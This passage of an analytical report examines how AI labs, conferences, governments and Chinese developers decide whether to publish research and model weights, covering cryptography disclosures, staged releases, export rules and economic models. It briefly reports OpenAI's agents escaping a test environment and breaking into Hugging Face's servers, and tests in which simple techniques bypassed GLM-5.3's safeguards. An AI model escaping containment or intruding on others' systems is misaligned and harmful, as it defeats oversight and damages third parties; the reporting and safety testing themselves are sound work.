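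Another drawback of keeping safety research private is that a method for detecting deception protects only the models of developers who know about it. If careful groups keep such methods to themselves, the least careful developers are the least likely to have them. This is a strong reason to publish techniques that mainly help with safety, but a weaker reason to publish basic discoveries about how models learn, which could help with almost anything. Most interpretability researchers, including those at Anthropic, have continued to publish.

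### Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

Conferences, by contrast, presume that a sound paper should be published. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked authors to add a statement about how their work might affect society. They also created a separate ethics review for papers that the ordinary reviewers flagged. An organiser whom Shevlane calls Taylor told him the ethics review was a response to papers from the previous year, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

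About 90% of papers in 2020 included a statement, and the statements averaged seven sentences. Some authors resented writing them or treated them as a joke. One said in a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Other authors found the exercise useful.

Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that year, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds, while accepting about 1,900 papers overall. In 2021 the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and dropped the separate statement, though they still expected authors to discuss possible harm. They accepted eight papers on condition of changes and rejected one, while nearly 7,000 papers failed for academic reasons. This kind of review rarely stops a paper, although a majority of the conference authors surveyed in 2019 had supported pre-publication review.

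According to Shevlane, conferences' power to reject dangerous papers was weak partly because rejection is all or nothing, and researchers would not tolerate a conference that used this power often. Another reason is that the papers most likely to be dangerous may also be the best ones, because they add most to what AI can do. For example, the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had hesitated to publish, won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS in 2020.

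Most papers also contribute a general technique, and its effects depend on what other people combine it with. Backpropagation, the method developers use to adjust a model's weights, became widely known through a 1986 paper. A reviewer at the time could not have predicted face recognition or chatbots, which needed far more computing power and many other ideas.

Authors also had an incentive to be bland. Khal, an academic researcher, said they avoided anything that might annoy a reviewer and wrote about uncontroversial subjects such as climate change. In one submission to the 2022 ICLR conference, the authors warned that AGI might escape human control. A reviewer asked them to be more specific about the implications of their own paper, and they replaced the warning with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact.

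Reviewers tended to focus on problems that authors could fix. When one paper used monkey brain scans to improve a computer vision system, the ethics reviewers asked how the researchers had treated the monkeys. The question was reasonable but unrelated to how people might use the system.

Rejecting a paper would not have contained a dangerous result anyway, because many authors post their papers online before or during review. When Szilard tried to keep fission results quiet in 1939, he relied on a stronger arrangement, in which a journal would record when it received a paper but delay publishing it, so that the discoverers could still prove they had been first. The attempt failed, but the arrangement addressed a problem that the Partnership on AI identified in AI, where researchers who withhold a risky discovery may lose credit for it because they cannot register it privately.

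In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers called the reviews educational and said they did not want to police submissions, so they did not count the low number of rejections as a failure. Their process may have made some researchers think harder about which projects to start. But it provides little evidence of how much those researchers valued openness, since almost none of them had to choose between publishing a paper and preventing harm.

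### Leaving out data and vetting readers in biology

Biologists had been arguing for years about whether to publish dangerous findings. In 2012, the journal *Nature* considered removing parts of a paper on bird flu. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already work under graded safety levels, with stricter precautions for greater risks. The Partnership on AI suggested that AI researchers could grade publication in a similar way. Developers of biological AI models have since tried several methods between full release and secrecy.

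In 2025, a project led by the non-profit Arc Institute published the weights, code and training data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. The researchers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, instead of restricting access to the model. They reported that the model performed poorly on those genomes as a result.

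This decision let them be open about nearly everything else, including the omission itself. Anyone can inspect the data or test the model. Outsiders can't do either when a company says it has made a private model safe. However, a skilled group could supply the missing data later, and other researchers have reported that further training can restore some of the lost ability. Like the removable safeguards in Commey's calculations, the omission therefore works better against casual misuse than against experts.

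In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the smallest version of its protein model ESM3 after removing sensitive data from the training data, and offered larger versions through an API.

Microsoft researchers discovered that AI tools could expose a weakness in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They told the companies and government officials, helped to improve the software, and then published a general account in *Science* in October 2025. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS holds the sensitive details and decides which researchers may see them.

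When someone finds a software flaw, a small number of companies could fix most of the problem once they knew about it. According to the Partnership on AI, AI researchers often have nobody equivalent to warn. Researchers who develop a method for making fake video could tell people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build detectors, so somebody would have to check those claims.

IBBIS also provides a gatekeeper without a direct stake in the paper, which most arrangements lack. Grover's lead author, by contrast, had looked up applicants' names on Google. An independent gatekeeper can still make mistakes or favour well-known institutions, but it has less reason to exclude scientists because they might criticise the work or compete with its authors.

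### Google DeepMind's delayed papers

An organisation can use the same tools, such as internal review and delay, for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish by placing a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and by requiring researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing.

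The sources said the main purpose was to protect Google's position against its rivals. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its competitors, in 2017. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing it now.

One employee said DeepMind had also stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rival models. Fear of misuse can't easily explain that decision, because a comparison between models would help attackers very little, though customers and regulators could learn a lot from it. The same employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company disputed this, saying DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws and regularly published them after giving the affected company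 time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

The account depends on anonymous staff, some of whom had left and may have resented the restrictions. Publications also help researchers get their next job, so their complaints weren't purely about scientific principle. But the embargo is useful evidence that a laboratory can become more secretive without changing its view of the dangers. The Partnership on AI had warned that a company might present a restrictive policy as responsible when its real aim was to protect intellectual property. To identify the real aim, an observer would need to know which papers the reviewers stopped. Stopping papers that help rivals or embarrass the company, rather than those that help attackers, would suggest that the reviewers were more worried about competition than safety.

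### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic decided to publish one set of discoveries about encryption and withhold another. It made the two decisions within days of each other, so a general preference for openness or secrecy can't explain the difference.

On 30 November, Anthropic released the first set, four papers that its unreleased Claude models had produced on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The most prominent paper described a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three strengthened confidence in a slower type of lattice system.

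The attack is important in theory but useless in practice. Each standard uses mathematical components of a certain size, *n*. If designers made these components larger and kept their number fixed, the attack's running time would grow roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculates that even against the weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks, which are already impractical, would need much less computation.

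The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers who, it says, serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic showed drafts to several of them and to the American government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Some members also work for technology companies, but readers don't have to trust them to accept the panel's assessment, since anyone can now check the papers.

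Publication gave defenders steps they could take. CIRG advised organisations to use the highest security levels they could, combine cryptographic methods based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, but in cryptography a serious attack that fails is evidence that a system is safe.

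In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not present in the newer post-quantum standards.

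Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains why the companies might treat the two sets differently. A defence against the withheld attacks exists, but organisations need years to install it everywhere. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, expect to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now could help attackers long before most defenders were ready, while a warning alone gives defenders a reason to hurry.

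Issuing a warning without details also causes problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement names no affected algorithm, so people who rely on Bitcoin, for example, can't tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures is at risk. American agencies also gave different impressions on 2 December. Three federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA) separately described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the threat is serious but not yet practical, though outsiders had no way to check.

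Secrecy is also hard to maintain. At the 2019 dinner where researchers acted as a review panel, Leibowicz and colleagues heard several participants say that leaks could force an organisation to decide before it was ready. *The Guardian* reported on 28 November that laboratories were holding back important cryptographic findings, and rumours spread over the weekend. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA then issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

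### The reported request for a pause

Governments can try to limit the research itself as well as its publication. *The New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it.

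VandeHei likewise reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. He wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

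On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed claims that it had asked for a pause. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing models for cryptographic ability before release, on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

The statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued the day before against slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose carefully when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes this caution from slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody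 can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

The two companies' experience supports her last point. If Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently within a few months, another capable laboratory might find them too. That also limits what careful disclosure can achieve, because secrecy would only delay attackers and help mainly if defenders move quickly. Secrecy can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored, hoping to decrypt them later.

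Her argument is weaker on theft, because a laboratory that makes a discovery creates something that can be stolen, even if it keeps the discovery secret. Leibowicz and colleagues' participants had a similar worry, and many thought it easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after finishing it. Which risk is greater depends on how well the laboratories protect their results and how close their rivals are, and the government probably knows more about both than the public does.

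Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she may benefit if demand for cryptography grows. The laboratories have an interest in continuing the research, and the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, might prefer to keep some weaknesses to itself. Each side's position therefore fits its interests as well as its stated concern for security.

Anthropic took scientific credit for the lattice papers but, at least for now, gave up most of the credit for the other findings by withholding the methods. Announcing that its models could find such weaknesses was good publicity, but publishing the methods would have been better. Fear of harm, and perhaps of the government's reaction, explains the decision to withhold them better than commercial interest does.

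### Who decides and who can check

| Decision | Who decided | What they presumed | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research after 2018 | Its own staff | Withhold | Almost nobody outside |
| NeurIPS papers | Conference organisers, advised by ethics reviewers | Publish | Anyone who reads the paper; many reviews are public |
| Evo 2 | Its developers | Publish all but selected data | Anyone with the skill to test the model |
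| Microsoft's DNA-screening study | Its authors, with IBBIS controlling the details | Publish a general account | Researchers whom IBBIS approves |
| DeepMind's strategic papers | The authors' colleagues and managers | Delay | Employees |
| Anthropic's lattice papers | Anthropic, after outside experts saw drafts | Publish | Anyone |
| The withheld cryptography findings | Anthropic and OpenAI, consulting the government | Warn the public but withhold the methods | The companies and American officials |

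The presumption matters most for findings whose effects nobody can predict. MIRI and NeurIPS could agree on all the facts about a theoretical paper, including that it might contribute to dangerous AI in some unknown way, and still reach opposite decisions. Their rules, like Thinking Machines' rule for releasing weights, contain a value judgement about who bears the burden of proof.

As with the GPT-2 models, the known cases probably make AI research look more open than it is. MIRI announced its policy, and DeepMind's became public because staff spoke to a journalist, but if a laboratory withholds a discovery without saying so, outsiders have no record to study.

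### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators can check some of what a company keeps secret, but they depend on the company for information. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about how far employees may go in providing that information. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

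OpenAI replied the next day. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations.

Korbak said he was told he had been fired over how he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter,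 he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share information for safety reasons and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Judging the case requires knowing what the researchers shared, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, but only the people involved know most of this.

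The three also worried that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if the company was right about the violations. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not realise that anything is missing.

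## Chinese laboratories and open weights

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their strongest models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private. Chinese developers may value openness more than American ones do, but any of several other factors could also help explain these decisions. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI trail the best American models, have fewer advanced chips and want foreign users, and their government can stop a release.

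### What DeepSeek's founder says

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a long interview with him that a Chinese business publication printed in July 2024, six months before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek had just published a model design that used 5% to 13% as much memory as the common design, and the interviewer asked what would stop competitors from copying it.

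Liang replied that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned respect. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models, Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source." He thought it was more important to build a strong technical ecosystem first.

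Translations differ on how explicitly Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, linked openness to recruitment. In the MR Online version, he says that giving back "attracts talent", while in ChinaTalk's he says only that it gives a company a cultural attraction. In both, he says that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, so openness probably helped DeepSeek hire them.

Liang also said that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". If he was right, DeepSeek wasn't giving up income for a principle. In 2024 it had no short-term plans to raise money. In May 2026 it completed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. DeepSeek has not gone back on his promise since, which is better evidence that he meant it. But Liang put up 40% of the money himself,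 so the other investors had less power to make him change course.

He sounds more commercial in an unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors. In it, he says "At bottom we are a company and have to think about staying alive" and hopes to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that DeepSeek can make money while giving its weights away because some companies would rather pay to use its API than run its models on their own machines, which earns DeepSeek nothing.

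Liang's enthusiasm for openness doesn't seem to be especially Chinese. A Reuters profile, republished by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, says he had adopted an open-source culture that people in the American technology industry used to defend. His remarks about respect and accomplishment also fit Merton's view that recognition is all a discoverer can claim. The national part of his thinking is about who contributes. He told his interviewer that Chinese companies had spent thirty years using other people's inventions and that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding", an obligation an American founder would have little reason to feel.

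Liang also says little about danger. ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety, and that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. Investors may not have asked. But if Liang thinks the danger is small or distant, his willingness to publish partly reflects that belief, and he could care about preventing harm as much as someone at Anthropic does. By contrast, Sutskever's private 2016 email suggests that OpenAI's founders were discussing the risks of sharing AI from the start.

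### Other Chinese developers

Liang is a poor guide to other Chinese developers, since ChinaTalk describes him as unusual among China's technology leaders. Evidence about less prominent developers is thin. Linåker and colleagues' interviewees included a developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The developer described students' enthusiasm for open source, but also said that the company had been unable to get a licence for Meta's Llama. The enthusiasm sounds like a value, but being refused a licence also gives a company a practical reason to support models that no one can stop it from using.

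The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues reached few researchers in China, and only those willing to answer in English. These respondents may have closer ties to foreign researchers than most Chinese engineers do, and so may be more likely to share foreign views. Neither source can show whether Chinese researchers as a group worry less about misuse or care more about openness.

Moonshot plainly wanted the kind of attention that R1 had brought DeepSeek, and this may have been another motive for publishing its weights. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, visited the company's stand at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. She reports that an excited employee told her, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" People who followed the company on social media got a chance to win free use of its models. However, one employee can't speak for the people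 who chose to publish the weights.

### Being behind and short of chips

Dean Ball has said that Chinese companies release open weights partly for ideological reasons and partly because they are behind. He works at OpenAI, which competes with them, so it would be more convenient for him to dismiss the ideological motive.

A laboratory that is behind its competitors has less to lose by releasing its weights, as was the case for Thinking Machines when it released Inkling. Free weights may also attract users who would otherwise never have tried the model.

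If this were the main reason, Chinese companies should become less open as they catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking tasks was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Chinese companies have continued to release open-weight models, which counts slightly against the explanation. A Chinese company taking the lead would be a much better test, because only then would publishing mean giving away something nobody else could sell.

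The shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a reason to release weights. A company that sells hosted access has to run its model for every customer, which takes chips it could use to train the next one. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) names this as one of the attractions of open release for Chinese start-ups. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was these bans, not money. In a January 2026 discussion on Chinese state television, translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, the entrepreneur Wang Qian said that few people still doubted whether China had enough talented researchers, but that gaps in computing power remained.

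Some strong Chinese models are closed. In 2025 Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service, and ByteDance did the same with its main Doubao models. Both companies were Chinese and behind the American leaders, so neither trait alone can explain why a company releases its models. Both also had large cloud-computing businesses. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than it sold to "bigger internet companies", which probably include Alibaba and ByteDance. The companies best able to serve customers themselves were therefore the ones that withheld strong models. This fits a commercial explanation better than one based on national values, though the companies may also differ in their values.

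### The value of foreign users

A Chinese company can also benefit from foreigners who never pay for its models. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen may send more business to Chinese cloud services, which would help Alibaba. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that many Chinese developers keep their models open to attract users.

The Chinese state gains from this too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's forum that the models' popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while there are few cheap, open American alternatives. Webster adds that open models undercut the high prices of American companies while the United States is trying to hold China back through chip controls. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress,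 treats open models as part of China's industrial strategy. It also notes that for most of the models it calls open, only the weights are public. Weights are enough to win users, but a developer who mainly wanted others to understand and rebuild its work would also publish the data and training code.

These national benefits may have little to do with a company's own reasons for publishing. Liang presumably knew that Beijing would welcome foreign interest in DeepSeek, but he would have had the same reasons to publish if Beijing hadn't cared. The national benefits better explain why the government has allowed the releases.

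### Xi Jinping's speech

China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 with his most detailed public remarks on AI. Under the first of four principles, he said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Under the second, he called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse.

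Webster disagrees with observers who took the first principle as a promise that open releases would continue whatever the risks. Chinese officials have long described development and security as equally important, and have written this into a regulation on generative AI. The government knows that the two can conflict but insists on both. He concludes that it supports open models but has not yet decided how to balance them against control. The phrase about open source also appeared in China's national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, so it could not originally have referred to their weights.

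Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reaches a similar view from the rest of the speech. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if China were fully committed to open models, since they are its best advertisement abroad, but Xi gave them only part of one sentence. Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying that wise people adapt to changing circumstances, then spoke of the need to prevent "loss of control". Sheehan warns that this phrase can refer to human control over AI, state control or control of an industry, so readers who take it only as a fear of runaway machines may misunderstand what Xi values.

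Xi's speech is weak evidence about companies' motives because it came after most of their decisions. DeepSeek had promised to remain open two years earlier. But Sheehan notes that people throughout the Chinese system will quote Xi's words to support their own aims, so a company that wants to publish can now present publishing as national policy, whatever its actual reasons.

Webster also asks why officials have tolerated the risks so far. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, since the state already checks identities online and watches the platforms with large audiences. The models also have some political limits built into their weights, and the most capable ones need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the government's mind. If so, the Chinese government judges misuse much as American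 advocates of restriction do, but differs on who needs protection.

Attention to safety may be rising partly because Chinese models have improved. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that when these models were well behind, Chinese officials saw the dangers of the most capable AI as distant. On this account, the models' progress changed officials' priorities, and their basic values need not have changed.

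### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model as the Shanghai conference began, and DigiChina thought the timing looked coordinated. The release alarmed American policymakers. Webster cites an American and British government assessment that found the hacking abilities of leading Chinese models still significantly behind. Kimi K3 therefore probably added only modestly to the risk of cyberattacks. Because Moonshot could publish it without choosing between openness and preventing a disaster, the release is weak evidence of how much the company values either.

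Z.AI faced a harder choice a month later with GLM-5.3. According to the company's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.AI tested, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3 on a test of turning real flaws into working attacks.

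Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first in controlled conditions. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who said that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The article also lists the protections Z.AI said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring what the model did and training it to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work on a hosted service, but anyone who runs the weights can leave them out.

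The delay was a shorter version of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which took nine months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent software flaws, but not to find and fix most of them. Z.AI lost little by waiting, and it gained both publicity for a powerful model and a reputation for responsibility.

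Z.AI may also have wanted to reassure its own government. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were talking to several companies, including Z.AI, about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Z.AI considered misuse before publishing, but not that concern for victims was its only motive.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The team concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it acknowledged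 that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and the comparison makes its own products look good. The claim about the model's abilities has some outside support, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The US government isn't neutral about Chinese AI either, but Z.AI's own scores also support the claim. The two companies disagree mainly about whether two weeks of caution was enough, and less about what the model can do.

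According to Anthropic's report, the company limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, which gave them about four months before Z.AI launched a comparable model. In that time they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Supporters of restriction can cite the flaws found, but critics can point out that the advantage lasted only until another company chose not to restrict its model.

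Defenders sometimes need models that no company controls. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because the company's questions set off the safety filters on closed models. This supports having capable open models available, but it doesn't show that publishing GLM-5.3 after two weeks was better than publishing it after six months.

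### The October 2026 export rules

In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought Beijing might soon change its approach. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) carries Reuters' report on the draft, and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, adds details from an account linked to Chinese state television.

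| What a company wants to share abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| A model trained on "important data" | Restricted, whatever its size |
| A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with over 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable | Restricted |
| An agent built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Banned |
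| Access through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

Companies can still export restricted technology from China, but they must register first. The ministries promised simpler licensing for open-source releases. The capability limit would currently affect few open models. MIT Technology Review reported in October that the top eight models on one leading ranking were all closed, so at most two open models could have made its top ten.

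The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, stresses a different aim, keeping core technology in the country. Hosted access fits both aims because it lets a company block harmful requests and keep control of the weights. But a limit based on a model's world ranking makes more sense for protecting a national lead than for preventing harm, because a model doesn't become safer when ten others overtake it.

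The draft also gives companies a reason to become more closed. A developer has to register to publish the weights of a restricted model, but can sell API access abroad without going through the new procedure. Schaefer expects rising training costs to make companies more closed too, since they will need more revenue from each model.

So far, the government does not seem to be using the rules to end open releases. The state-linked account said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply but was not doing so. If a Chinese company now stops publishing its best weights, outsiders will need to know whether it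 asked for permission to tell whether the company or the government made the decision.

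## Whether commercial interest explains release decisions without values

Commercial interest could explain most of the release decisions described so far, even if nobody involved cared about openness or misuse. A company whose models trail the best ones publishes the weights to win users, and a company with the best model keeps its weights private to charge for access. The first then talks about spreading power, and the second about preventing harm. Someone who accepted this explanation would predict releases from a company's income and its models' ranking, and ignore its leaders' stated values.

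Fear of misuse predicts some of the same decisions as commercial interest, because a cautious developer would also hold back its strongest models and publish weaker ones. We therefore can't conclude that commercial interest is the reason from the fact that the best models are closed. Cases where profit conflicts with caution or with openness are more useful evidence.

### When it pays to open a model

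*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the release decision as a game between two players. A generalist has built a general-purpose model with performance α₀. A specialist, such as a medical software company, can adapt the model and raise its performance to α₁. This final performance also determines how much revenue the two companies share. The generalist first chooses an openness level ω, from near 0 (tightly controlled access) to 1 (everything public). The specialist then decides how much to invest.

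Opening the model costs the generalist its fees. If it would take a share δ of the revenue from a closed model, it takes only δ(1 − ω) from a partly open one. In return it gains a share εω in reputation and other indirect benefits, and it saves on running costs, *c* per unit of performance, because users run the model on their own machines. It also pays α₀ω to document the release and manage its risks. Without regulation, the generalist's payoff is:

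(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − cα₁(1 − ω) − α₀ω

An open model costs the specialist less to adapt, so the specialist improves it more. Its best choice is α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

Suppose that δ is 0.5, ε is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. The generalist's payoffs are then as follows.

| Starting performance | Controlled access (ω = 0.1) | Full openness (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, α₀ = 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
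| Strong model, α₀ = 1 | 0.301 | −0.565 |

With full openness, the specialist raises the weak model's performance from 0.1 to 0.55. The generalist earns more from a small share of the improved model's revenue than from a large share of the little it would otherwise bring in. The strong model earns well without the specialist's help, so the generalist keeps control of it. With these numbers, the generalist switches from opening to controlling when the model's initial performance reaches about 0.13.

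Qiu and colleagues found the same general pattern when they let the players bargain over δ. They compared this pattern with real releases, such as Google's release of weaker open models alongside its stronger closed ones.

Values could be hidden in this formula. The term ε stands for indirect benefits like reputation, but a developer who simply liked giving models away would behave as if ε were higher. With ε at 1, the highest value allowed, the owner of the strong model publishes it, because opening it yields 0.45 and controlling it yields 0.37. The release cost α₀ω includes managing safety risks, according to Qiu and colleagues, and without it the switch would come at a performance of about 1.4 instead of 0.13. The formula therefore can't distinguish a developer protecting its profits from one who withholds a model because making it safe to publish would be too much work.

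Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure the incentives for openness using data from Hugging Face and models' documentation. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. They explain the gap by future gains, which come when outside developers adapt the model, its owner learns from their work, and the improved next version attracts more users.

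But Jamison and Yu inferred the size of those future gains from the companies' own choices, assuming that each company picked the level of openness that was most profitable over the long run. If a company published partly on principle, they would have counted that motive as expected profit. Their result is good evidence that quick returns can't explain the releases, but either expected long-term profit or generosity could.

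### What bond investors seem to expect

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently. He compared yields on long-term US government bonds 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, of which 23 were open-weight and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. When he combined the two groups, the movements roughly cancelled out.

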